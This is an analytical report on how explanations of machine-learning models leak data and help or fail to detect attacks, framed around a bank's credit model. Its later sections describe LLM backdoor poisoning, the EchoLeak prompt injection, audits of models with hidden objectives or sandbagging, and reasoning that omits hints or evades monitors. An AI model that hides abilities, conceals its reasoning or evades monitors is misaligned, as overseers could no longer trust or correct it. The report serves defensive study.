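The comparison with predictions alone probably exaggerates the benefit of counterfactuals. Copies built from predictions alone matched the true outcome 76.1% of the time on Adult and 77.9% on Default Credit. The more common outcome in each dataset occurs almost exactly that often, so the copies may have given nearly everyone the same answer. Counterfactuals avoid this problem because each query also supplies an example with the opposite outcome. An attacker without explanations could try to balance the two outcomes in other ways, but the experiment did not test this.

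*SoK* recommends measuring what an explanation adds by holding the attacker's knowledge, queries and method fixed, and changing only whether the attacker sees the explanation. One study that nearly did this found that the copy's accuracy rose by up to 1.25 and 1.53 percentage points on two simple image datasets, and by up to 9.25 and 7.45 on two harder ones. The study used feature attributions rather than counterfactuals, so its figures can't be used to correct those in the table, but they suggest that the benefit can be much smaller than a comparison with a weak baseline implies.

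Since 2020, research has concentrated on reducing the number of queries attacks need. *DualCF* (2022) found that copies trained on counterfactuals misplace the decision boundary when the original queries are far from it, especially when there are few queries. It addresses this by gathering examples from both sides of the boundary. *SoK* reports that by 2025 Khouna and colleagues could reconstruct decision trees and random forests exactly, in many settings with far fewer queries than an earlier method. Their attack needs locally optimal counterfactuals, but it matters to lenders because many credit models are tree ensembles. Another attack, which used LIME and SHAP to choose its queries, worked well on a small medical model with 100 queries but failed on images.

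A broker who handles many loan customers could collect 100 explanations in the normal course of business.

### Identifying people in the training data

Extraction mainly harms the bank, while membership inference harms its past borrowers. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) tested whether a feature attribution reveals that a record was in the training data. Half the records in each test were members, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The main attack measured how much a record's gradient varied across features and guessed "member" when the variance was low. Training tends to push the decision boundary away from the training records, which leaves the output flatter around them.

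| Dataset | Features | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack using gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping histories) | 600 | 100% | 75% | Succeeded |
| Texas (hospital stays) | 6,170 | 98% | 52% | Succeeded |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 3,072 | 97% | 29% | Ineffective |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 3,072 | 93% | 53% | Ineffective |
| Hospital (diabetic patients) | 127 | 64% | 61% | No better than guessing |
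| Adult (census incomes) | 14, or 104 after encoding | 85% | 85% | No better than guessing |

A large gap between training and test accuracy is a sign of overfitting, which generally makes membership inference easier. The models for Hospital and Adult barely overfitted. The CIFAR-100 model had the largest gap, but the attack still failed because gradients varied too much from one photograph to another to reveal membership. In synthetic data, Shokri and colleagues found almost no connection between gradient size and membership with up to about 100 features, but a clear one with roughly 1,000 to 10,000. A credit model with 20 features therefore seems fairly safe from this attack.

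Integrated Gradients also leaked membership, but somewhat less than plain gradients did. SmoothGrad gave the attacker no advantage over guessing. Shokri and colleagues attribute this to the unrealistic altered inputs it uses, which can also make an explanation less faithful. They also found that explanations added nothing when the attacker already knew the model's error on each record. Explanations therefore pose the greatest risk when a service hides its scores but still explains its decisions, which is roughly the situation of a refused applicant.

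Explanations based on influence functions were far more revealing, because they show the user actual training records. An attacker could reconstruct almost the entire training set when the data had many features. Unusual records influence many predictions and so appear more often, which put the data of minorities at particularly high risk. A bank that explained loan refusals by showing similar past loans would disclose former borrowers' records even without an attack.

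Newer attacks can succeed even on tabular data with few features. In a study that *SoK* summarises, Pawelczyk and colleagues inferred membership from the distance between a record and its counterfactual. On a dataset of home-equity credit applications, one version identified 5.13% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members. Among 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, it would make about 51 correct accusations and 10 false ones. Several versions performed close to guessing on Adult and on diabetes data. In *Explanations Leak* (2026), access to counterfactuals raised an attack's accuracy on brain-wave recordings from 58% to 77%, according to *SoK*.

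Attacks on image models have also improved since 2019, but only partly because of explanations. Liu and colleagues used explanations to decide which parts of an image to alter, then observed how the model's confidence fell. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, they identified 2.2% to 3.7% of members of a CIFAR-100 training set. A version of the attack without explanations also beat older methods by a wide margin. *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) applied attribution-based attacks to fine-tuned foundation models, which are large networks trained for general use, without training any model from scratch.

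Reviewers disagree about whether better explanations leak more information. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that privacy and explanation quality conflict, because higher-quality attributions appeared to leak more. *SoK* rejects this as a general rule, since an explanation can be useful to a person and still omit the numbers an attack needs. *DeepLeak* (2026) supports the second view, because in its tests of 15 methods, properties such as sensitivity and sparsity predicted leakage better than the type of method did.

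An explanation can also reveal private information about the person it describes. In the credit example, someone who knows that income has a weight of 0.8 and sees an attribution of 0.40 can work out that the applicant's income is 0.5. Toma and Kikuchi proved that such reconstruction is exact for linear regression with exact Shapley values. Duddu and Boutet inferred race and sex from explanations of models that had never received either feature, which was possible because other features were correlated with race and sex. The bank should therefore store its explanations as carefully as the applications.

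### Reasoning traces of language models

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before answering. Users can read the trace as an explanation, although it may not match what the model computes. A trace also helps anyone trying to copy the model's abilities. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) cites substantial gains on reasoning tasks when a copy learns from traces rather than final answers alone. Some developers therefore publish only summaries, but *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that, after further training, copies made from summaries performed about as well as copies made from full traces. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) proposes altering the traces instead, which means users would no longer see the steps the model actually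 wrote.

These results concern extraction. Little research so far has examined membership inference through language models' explanations, so the findings on tabular data and images may not apply to the language model that summarises payslips for the bank.

### Secrecy and the claim to reasons

Security advice generally favours disclosing less. One of the UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Machine learning principles*, "Minimise an adversary's knowledge", warns that attackers often start with reconnaissance and that published details of a model's performance, architecture or training data can help them. If a bank reveals which open-source model it has fine-tuned, for example, an attacker can develop an attack on another copy of that model. But the principle also calls for weighing the benefits of sharing information against the risks.

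The counterfactual experiments suggest that protecting information about the data matters more than protecting the architecture. Knowing the architecture gave Aïvodji and colleagues no significant advantage. After 1,000 queries on the Adult dataset, fidelity was about 95% when they had similar records and about 85% when they knew nothing about the data. Keeping the data secret would still give a lender limited protection against a rival, which has loan records of its own.

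Andrew Burt, a co-author of *Beyond Explainability*, called the wider conflict the "AI transparency paradox" in a 2019 article for Harvard Business Review. Information about a model is useful but also creates risks for the organisation that produces it. Burt suggested managing this information through legal privilege, which keeps certain communications with lawyers confidential. The Next Web (2019) objected that companies would use lawyers to hide their work. *Is security through obscurity back?* (2019), a short blog post, replied with experience from a cancer-detection model. Every physician asked why the model suspected cancer in a particular patient.

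The blog post's title refers to a long-standing objection in computer security to relying on secrecy. Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system should remain secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except a secret key. A machine learning model has no real equivalent of a key, because every answer it gives reveals something about it, but the objection still applies. Attackers can build their own explanations from a model's predictions, and *SoK* reports that these give them part of the advantage they would get from official explanations. Withholding explanations also doesn't stop an attack by an employee who has the model file.

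Complete secrecy is unlawful for most lenders under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* and the US rules on adverse-action notices. IEEE Spectrum's *It's Too Easy to Hide Bias in Deep-Learning Systems* gives one motive for such rules, which is that opaque systems may hide evidence of illegal discrimination. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that an organisation may claim secrecy to protect itself rather than the public. They want regulators and courts to treat claims about trade secrets and "gaming" as rebuttable, and to presume that more disclosure is due when error rates differ between social groups or when one type of error is much more common than the other. They define gaming as behaviour that earns undeserved benefits, so paying off debt after reading an explanation does not count.

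### What the compromises cost

Organisations can give different explanations to different audiences. Cofone and Strandburg suggest, for instance, publishing error rates while showing code only to regulators. The bank could give applicants their main reasons, loan officers a feature attribution, and validators full access. The detailed explanations stay as faithful as before, but applicants get less advice and cannot check their reasons against the model. The arrangement also works only if nobody passes on the detailed explanations. *SoK* treats leaked or shared reports as a separate route of attack. Defending against it requires access controls, encryption, limits on storage time and logs of who has read what.

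Query limits work best against attacks that need many queries. The counterfactual attack reached 97% fidelity on Default Credit after 100 queries, so a cap of 1,000 would not stop it. Its queries do not depend on earlier answers, which makes them hard to distinguish from ordinary use, and an attacker can divide them among several accounts. A bank that verifies identities can prevent this more easily than an anonymous web service can. Limiting formal applications has little effect on honest applicants, but a strict limit on an online tool that shows how a smaller loan would affect the decision would make the tool much less useful. A limit should also reflect how much each answer contains, because a single gradient can hold thousands of numbers.

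Coarser reasons hide the exact boundary but make the advice less useful. If the bank rounded changes in debt up to the nearest 0.5, it would tell the refused applicant to reduce debt by 0.50 rather than 0.16, about three times as much as necessary. Offering one counterfactual instead of several also reduces leakage, since Aïvodji and colleagues found that fidelity rose with more counterfactuals, but the applicant may be unable to follow the one suggestion. The written reasons in a US refusal notice are coarser still, but the attacks in *SoK* mostly use numerical explanations or image maps, so they do not measure how much protection written reasons give.

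Adding noise to explanations has had mixed results. In one extraction experiment reported in *SoK*, a simple alteration of the explanations changed the accuracy of the attacker's copy by at most 0.65 percentage points. Against membership inference, the clipping, masking and noise in *DeepLeak* reduced leakage by 46.5% to 95% and made explanations at most 3.3% less useful on average. Some people's explanations could still have become much worse, because the 3.3% is an average.

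The bound that differential privacy places on membership inference has an exact form. Let M be a randomised training procedure, D and D′ two training sets that differ in one record, and S any set of possible results. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

A small ε means the result would be almost equally likely with or without any one borrower's record, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. If δ is zero, a membership attack that wrongly flags 1% of non-members can correctly flag at most e^ε per cent of members. This limit is 2.7% when ε is 1, and any ε below about 1.6 would rule out the 5.13% on the home-equity data. When ε is 5, the limit exceeds 100%, so it doesn't restrict the attack at that false alarm rate.

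An explanation calculated only from a differentially private model cannot weaken the model's privacy guarantee. However, a SHAP tool that compares applicants with real past loans uses private data again, so it needs its own protection. The guarantee also does not cover a new applicant's data.

Liu and colleagues found that training a model with differential privacy at practical settings reduced membership inference but could substantially damage accuracy and explanation quality. An explanation can still be faithful to the noisier model, but that model may make worse lending decisions, and its shifted decision boundary can make counterfactual advice harder to follow. The bank could instead leave the model unchanged and generate counterfactuals with differential privacy. In one such experiment, model extraction was little more successful than without explanations, but the counterfactuals kept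 only some of their usefulness.

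## Experiments on using explanations to detect attacks

An explanation might expose a backdoor that ordinary accuracy tests miss. Suppose someone poisons the bank's credit model so that it approves anyone who lists an obscure employer. The model still scores past loans normally. But if an application named this employer, a feature attribution would attribute most of the approval to it, giving a validator good reason to investigate.

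The validator sees this only if the application contains the trigger. In experiments, explanation tools have done well when the investigator already had examples of the attack, and much worse when the investigator had none.

### Attribution patterns in adversarial examples

*When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning* (Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai, 2019) uses feature attributions to detect evasion. It builds on the theory that adversarial examples exploit fragile features, which predict the right answer on ordinary data but change under small alterations. If so, a network should classify an altered image for unusual reasons, even if the image looks normal to a person.

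One detection method uses SHAP to calculate how much each neuron in one of a neural network's last layers contributes to each possible class. For a network that sorts CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes, a layer of 64 neurons gives 640 numbers per image, called a signature. A second network, the detector, learns to distinguish the signatures of normal images from those of adversarial ones. In one example, the first network misclassified an altered picture of a car as a cat, and the picture's signature combined parts of the usual car and cat patterns.

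The main measure was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the detector scores a random adversarial example higher than a random normal image. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The detector reached 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on handwritten digits. When Fidel and colleagues left one type of attack out of the training data and tested the detector on it, the results were about the same, at 0.965 and 0.973. The detector therefore needed adversarial examples to train on, but they didn't have to come from the type of attack it was tested on.

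The false-alarm rate matters more in practice, where attacks are likely to be rarer than in experiments. Fidel and colleagues report high detection rates for most attacks when 5% of normal images cause a false alarm. Suppose a bank uses a detector with that false-alarm rate, and it catches 90% of manipulated loan applications. If 100 of 100,000 applications are manipulated, the detector flags 90 of them and 4,995 honest ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct. In the experiment, 46% of the CIFAR-10 test images were adversarial, so a far larger share of alarms were correct.

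It is also unclear how much SHAP contributed. When a layer feeds directly into a linear calculation, a neuron's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between its activation (its output for that image) and its average activation. The signatures may therefore contain little that the activations do not. Training the same detector on plain activations would be a fair test of this, but the experiments do not include that comparison. One earlier detector that Fidel and colleagues review adds noise to an image and checks how the network's output changes. Without any explanation method, it caught between 91.6% and 99.1% of adversarial examples with false-alarm rates of 0.2% to 4.8%, though on a smaller range of attacks.

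Detectors often fail against attackers who know of them, and Fidel and colleagues left that test to future work.

The method may also suit images better than loan applications. A false income of €60,000 gets the same attributions as a true one if the rest of the form is the same, so the bank would still have to check salary payments.

### Activation clustering and poisoned training data

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) looked for poisoned records in the training data rather than for attacks on a model in use. In one example, a traffic-sign classifier learns to label a stop sign with a sticky note on it as a speed-limit sign. It gives real speed-limit signs the same label for different reasons, so its internal activations should differ between the two.

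The defender trains the network on the suspect data, then runs every training example through it and records the activations of the last hidden layer. The defender groups the examples by label, reduces each example's activations to ten numbers, and divides each group into two clusters with the standard k-means algorithm. In a poisoned class, one cluster should contain the legitimate examples and the other the poisoned ones. The method does not require any data known to be clean.

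On handwritten digits with 10% of the data poisoned, activation clustering separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw images was 58.6% accurate, which is worse than labelling every image clean. With 33% poisoned, raw clustering improved to 90.8%, so using the network's activations helped more when less of the data was poisoned. Activation clustering made no errors on traffic signs or film reviews.

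K-means always produces two clusters, even from clean data, so the defender also needs a rule for deciding whether a class is poisoned. Chen and colleagues examined ten classes, each in a clean and a poisoned version. Their most reliable rule removes a cluster, trains a new model without it, and checks whether the new model gives the removed examples a different label. A cheaper rule looks for an unusually small cluster. Another uses the silhouette score, which measures how clearly the two clusters separate. Applying these rules to the published results gives the following rates:

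| Rule for flagging a class | Poisoned classes flagged | Clean classes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| New model mostly gives the removed cluster another label | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Smaller cluster holds less than 20% of the class | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Silhouette score of at least 0.10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Silhouette score of at least 0.15 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The defender can also inspect a suspicious cluster. In the film-review experiment, the main topics in a small cluster of supposedly negative reviews included the words "good" and "fun", along with the attacker's trigger. Once the defender has confirmed that a cluster is poisoned, relabelling its examples and training the model a little longer can remove the backdoor. For handwritten digits, this reduced error rates from 31–35% to below 2%.

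These results do not hold for all backdoors. According to the survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), the activations of clean and poisoned examples separate poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested the method on backdoors in networks that nobody had poisoned. Silhouette scores did not distinguish sets containing triggered images from clean sets, and many clean sets scored higher. This test is harder than the original one because the network never learned the trigger from a separate group of mislabelled examples.

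In a credit model, a cluster might also reflect an ordinary difference between borrowers, such as whether they own or rent their homes. Chen and colleagues tested a similar problem by combining the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, and the method still separated out the poisoned examples. The method requires a neural network, however, so a bank that scores applicants with decision trees would need a substitute for the activations.

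### Blind tests of explanation tools

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether people could find a defect in a model without knowing what it was. The defect was reliance on a spurious cue, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to it. For example, they added a hospital's tag to all the hand X-rays of children before puberty, so that the network learned to associate the tag with that age group. Other models learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as defective if adding the cue to an image changed its answer to the associated class more than 85% of the time. A model that changes its answer when a tag appears behaves much like one with a backdoor, although the cues in this study were not attacks.

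When an X-ray contained the tag, the gradient-based methods generally highlighted it. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, their maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 against an ideal map that marked only the tag. Maps from a sound model, which did not use the tag, still scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so a validator who saw the tag highlighted could easily have rejected that model. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the investigator was looking for it.

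In the user study, 200 people judged models that classified dog breeds. About half had trained a machine learning model before, and only some knew about the possible cues. Participants saw either no explanation or explanations from SmoothGrad, influence functions, or TCAV (which tests whether a model responds to a concept the user has named). They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 for "definitely not" to 5 for "definitely". The table gives the median ratings.

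| Explanation | Cue unknown, sound model | Cue unknown, defective model | Cue known, sound model | Cue known, defective model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only participants who used TCAV and knew about the cue rejected the defective model. Among participants who didn't know about the cue, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered its median rating by a point to 3, so the explanations seem to have raised some doubt. But a rating of 3 is neutral, and an organisation that approved models at that level would have approved this one.

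*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post-hoc explanations may reveal unknown cues after all. It proposes comparing explanation methods by how their output differs between defective and sound models. The two positions are partly compatible, because a person may not notice a measurable difference between two sets of explanations. A validator also rarely has a sound copy of the same model for comparison.

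*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanation tools could help people rediscover planted backdoors. The researchers planted 12 in an image classifier. The triggers were small pictures pasted into an image, visual styles such as wood grain, or ordinary objects such as a fork. The classifier's accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points, a loss that an ordinary test might have detected without revealing its cause.

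They first tested 16 attribution methods on images that already contained the pasted triggers. Most of the methods struggled to locate a trigger better than an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines in an image without using the classifier. Without this comparison, a validator might have taken an outline of the trigger as evidence that the method explained the model's behavior.

The next test used feature synthesis, which needs no images containing the trigger. It generates images that push the classifier towards a chosen answer, in the hope that they will resemble the trigger. Each participant saw images from one of nine methods, or from all nine together, and chose the trigger from eight options. Each of these ten conditions had 100 participants. Guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time, and no single method helped people choose correctly more than half the time. All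 nine together did best overall, but not by a statistically significant margin. No method revealed the visual styles.

The best individual methods came from research on adversarial attacks, which fits the close mathematical relationship between attacks and explanations. Real investigations would probably be harder than this test, because the participants had a short list of possible triggers, while a bank would have to consider every employer, postcode and combination of features. Casper and colleagues also note that networks learn planted backdoors unusually strongly, which may make the backdoors easier to find than natural defects.

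### How little poison a language model needs

Poisoned data may be a tiny fraction of a large language model's training data. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of that data, which would make larger models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish when a trigger appeared in the text.

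About 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to succeed at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned existing models to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, the number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their percentage. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German.

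Reading samples of the data would be unlikely to reveal so few poisoned documents. If clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model would have trained on about 155 million documents. Someone who read 10,000 of them at random would have a 1.6% chance of seeing at least one of the 250 poisoned documents. Activation clustering would have a similar problem, because it succeeded in tests where 10% or more of a class was poisoned, and 250 documents would barely affect how k-means divides 155 million.

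Given these experiments, a bank cannot safely assume that a supplier's language model is secure just because its training data are vast. The experiments do not show, however, that 250 documents would be enough for today's largest models, or for a backdoor that causes more complex behaviour than gibberish.

### Audits of models with hidden behaviour

When investigators cannot find the poison in the data, they can look for unwanted behaviour in the trained model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, gave a language model a hidden objective and asked other researchers to find it. The team taught the model about supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model also exploited other flaws that it had not been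 rewarded for exploiting.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the model had acquired it. Three teams had access to the model's internals and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only query the model and did not find it. The successful teams searched the training data, tried prompts designed to expose unusual behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. Because these teams also had the training data, their success does not show how much an explanation tool alone would have helped.

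That game used only one model, which had a hidden objective, so it could not measure how often auditors would wrongly flag a model without one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by including some models that sandbagged, meaning that they concealed an ability during a test, and some that did not. A team of three or four investigators received five models and had to identify which were sandbagging, and on which tasks. They also had a weaker model that they knew was not sandbagging.

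In the first phase, the team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, varying prompts and examining the models' internals. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three benign ones, some of which behaved oddly for harmless reasons. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, gave better evidence than the transcripts but produced false alarms, and the team found the probe results hard to trust.

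In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models further. One correct demonstration of a test task restored a sandbagging model's full performance. This helped the team identify the model it had missed, but some models that were not sandbagging also improved with training, and the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues therefore consider this training better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. The final game had only five models and one team, so these results illustrate what can go wrong but do not provide reliable error rates.

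*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested automated auditing on a larger benchmark of 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive agreement with users or a secret political loyalty. The models did not disclose these behaviours when asked directly. An investigating program built on a language model tried to identify each behaviour with different sets of tools. The most effective tools used other language models to generate a wide variety of prompts. Models that had acquired their behaviour through training on synthetic documents were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations.

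This is useful for the bank's payslip summariser, which SR 26-2 excludes, because a bank can send many varied prompts to a model it doesn't own. The fourth team's failure in the Anthropic game is a reason not to rely on prompts alone, although the tools for generating them have improved since.

### Written reasoning as an explanation

A language model's written reasoning is another explanation that an investigator might use to detect an attack. Suppose a letter to the bank contains a hidden instruction to summarise the applicant's finances favourably. If the model follows the instruction and mentions it in its reasoning, the loan officer or a monitoring program can catch the attack. But reasoning that omits the instruction may make the summary look sound.

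In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often a model's reasoning mentions a hint that influenced its answer. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the answers. The six kinds of hint included a user's opinion, an answer key in the question's metadata and what looked like leaked grading code. If a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged using the hint, and corrected for switches that would have happened by chance. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

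At these rates, someone reading the reasoning would miss most of the hints that affected an answer. The figures don't transfer directly to prompt injection, because a hint about a multiple-choice question is less conspicuous than an instruction in a letter. They also depend on which language model judges whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. A newer judge rated R1's reasoning as much more faithful than an older judge did on the same transcripts. Recent models tend to follow incorrect hints less often than correct ones, so an average over both can hide a difference that matters to a bank, which is mainly concerned about misleading information.

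Other research finds written reasoning more useful, though not necessarily complete. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models trained to reason at length are generally more faithful than others, but not entirely so. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) measured whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer. Several leading models did well on difficult tasks. A model may have to write out the steps of a hard problem to solve it, but can copy a hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Emmons and colleagues intend their measure to complement, not replace, tests with models that try to evade monitoring.

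Reasoning can also be faithful and still not help a monitor. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work that separates faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well someone can detect important behaviour by reading the reasoning. A model that truthfully describes part of its reasoning but leaves out a key factor may appear faithful but be hard to monitor. Monitorability varied sharply between model families.

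Developers' reports on their 2026 models give mixed evidence. Anthropic states that Claude Opus 4.8's written reasoning reflects its later behaviour well, but it also found hints that the model could recognise when it was being evaluated. If a model behaves better under evaluation, such an assessment could be too favourable.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports the opposite trend. Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information. The system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial". When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded.

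Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning, scoring 60.9% on this measure compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the news site Forkast. Yet OpenAI considers Astra better aligned overall and found no evidence of messages hidden within unrelated text. A model can therefore misbehave less often but be harder to catch when it does. OpenAI concludes that developers need auditing techniques beyond reading a model's reasoning.

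### Prior knowledge, access and simpler tests

The experiments differ in how much the investigators knew, what they could examine, and whether a simpler method would have worked. These differences explain much of the gap between the near-perfect detection of poisoned digits and the poor results in the sandbagging game.

| Experiment | Known in advance | Access | Simpler test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP signatures | Examples of related attacks | Internals and each input | Adding noise gave comparable rates on fewer attacks |
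| Activation clustering | That poison might form a separate group | Internals and training data | Clustering raw data was much worse at 10% poison |
| Spurious cues | The cue, or nothing about it | Explanations of the model's decisions | Ratings without explanations did not reveal the defect |
| Planted image backdoors | Eight possible triggers | Internals | An edge detector rivalled most attribution methods |
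| Hidden objective | No details of the objective or training | Internals and data for three teams, queries for one | Data searches and prompts also helped |
| Sandbagging | That some models might be sandbagging | Internals, then further training | Training on one correct answer worked best |
| Hints in questions | The exact hint | Answers and written reasoning | Removing the hint revealed its effect directly |

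Activation clustering has the clearest advantage over its simpler alternative. In the hint experiment, by contrast, the researchers did not need the written reasoning to learn that a hint had changed the answer. They asked the question again without the hint and compared the answers. A bank can do the same with its payslip summariser by removing a suspicious letter and generating the summary again. Even if an attacker has falsified the credit model's attribution, a validator can replace the suspicious employer with an ordinary one and check whether the model still approves the application.

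Validators need some idea of what to remove before they can run such a test. An explanation can help them form one, but Adebayo and Casper's experiments suggest that people often miss an unfamiliar defect even when they have an explanation. Validators might therefore use attributions to choose what to test, and practice on a mix of sound and defective models to learn how often they raise false alarms.

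A bank's access to a model limits what it can do, even before it interprets an explanation. If the bank built the model, it can keep the training data, record the model's internals if there are any, and retrain without suspicious records. If it uses a supplier's language model through a query service, it has roughly the same access as the team that failed to find the hidden objective, and would need the supplier or an independent auditor to examine the model and its training data.

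## Incidents, practitioner surveys and audits of documentation

Laboratory experiments can show that an attack works, but not how often anyone attempts it. Evidence about practice comes from incident records, surveys and audits of published documentation, and is much patchier than the experimental evidence. An incident enters the record only if somebody notices and decides to publish it. Survey respondents describe their own organisations, and usually nobody checks their answers.

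### Proofpoint's spam filter

The spam filter from Proofpoint, an email security company, wrote scores into each message's header, technical information that most users never see. In 2019, researchers at Silent Break Security collected those scores and trained a copy of the filter on them, a technique called model extraction. They then used the copy to prepare for evasion by learning how to write emails that the real filter would score favourably.

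The weak point was the header, a transparency feature. According to Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), customers mainly used it to see scoring results in other software. But some mail servers returned undeliverable messages with the header still attached, so the scores could also reach outsiders. A bank could create a similar leak by sending exact credit scores to a broker's website when the broker needs only the decision.

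NIST published the flaw in March 2020 as CVE-2019-20634, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Proofpoint accepted that the flaw affected every version of the product but disputed how much it mattered. The product did not use the copied score directly to block spam. Proofpoint also updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers ran the old engine alongside a newer one that adjusted its scores for each recipient. A copy would probably lose accuracy under these conditions, but Proofpoint gave no measurements of how quickly.

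Proofpoint rated the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. The rating includes a small loss of confidentiality for the leaked scores but no loss of integrity. It therefore leaves out the unwanted email that might get through because of the leak, even though getting such email through is the main reason to copy a spam filter. The standard scoring system was designed for ordinary software flaws.

The researchers made the attack public themselves at the DerbyCon security conference. In its response, Proofpoint did not mention any alert or log entry that revealed the copying. It mainly recommended rejecting messages to non-existent recipients before they reached other mail servers, which stops the leak but does not detect someone who already has a copy. Customers could also remove the header without affecting the filter's performance.

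### Tay and Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is an older and better-known case. In March 2016, Twitter users got it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. The attack was easy to notice because Tay posted in public. Some of its worst posts repeated users' words on command, which does not require any change to the model, though people often cite Tay as an example of poisoning because it was supposed to learn from its conversations.

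A 2025 prompt injection case is closer to the bank's payslip summariser. The security company Aim Security found that a hidden instruction in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant built on language models, disclose internal data. The recipient did not have to click on anything. Aim Security called the flaw EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it on its own servers and said no customers had been affected. The public catalogue lists it as CVE-2025-32711.

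EchoLeak was an indirect prompt injection that worked because one system could read untrusted messages, access confidential files and send information out. A feature attribution for a single answer would not have revealed that combination of permissions. As with Proofpoint, outside researchers found the flaw. Customers had to rely on Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited it, because they could not inspect all of Microsoft's logs.

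### Gaps in the incident record

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), a team at Microsoft, called for a shared catalogue of attacks on machine learning in *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*. The US nonprofit MITRE already ran such a catalogue of conventional attacks for security staff, and it now also runs ATLAS, a public collection of techniques and case studies for attacks on AI. MITRE says it now releases ATLAS updates monthly and that users can filter techniques by maturity to separate emerging threats from established ones. It has also published a first rapid response report on emerging incidents.

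Some case studies in ATLAS describe tests by researchers rather than crimes. PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, a copy of the ATLAS record, labels the Proofpoint case an "exercise", which means a test of this kind. Estimates of how often criminals attack models should exclude such cases if they are based on ATLAS.

The same event can also appear in several databases. The AI Vulnerability Database's entry on the Proofpoint case (AVID, 2023) cites both the ATLAS case study and the CVE record, so someone who added up the databases could count the case several times. The entry classifies the attack as an adversarial example, although the researchers first had to copy the model. A search of AVID's categories for model extraction could therefore miss the case.

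Published findings over-represent commercial products that researchers can buy or access, because researchers can test them and gain a reputation by reporting what they find. A bank that discovers manipulation of its own credit model has little reason to tell anyone except its supervisor. The model has no outside users who need a patch, so it would not normally receive a CVE number.

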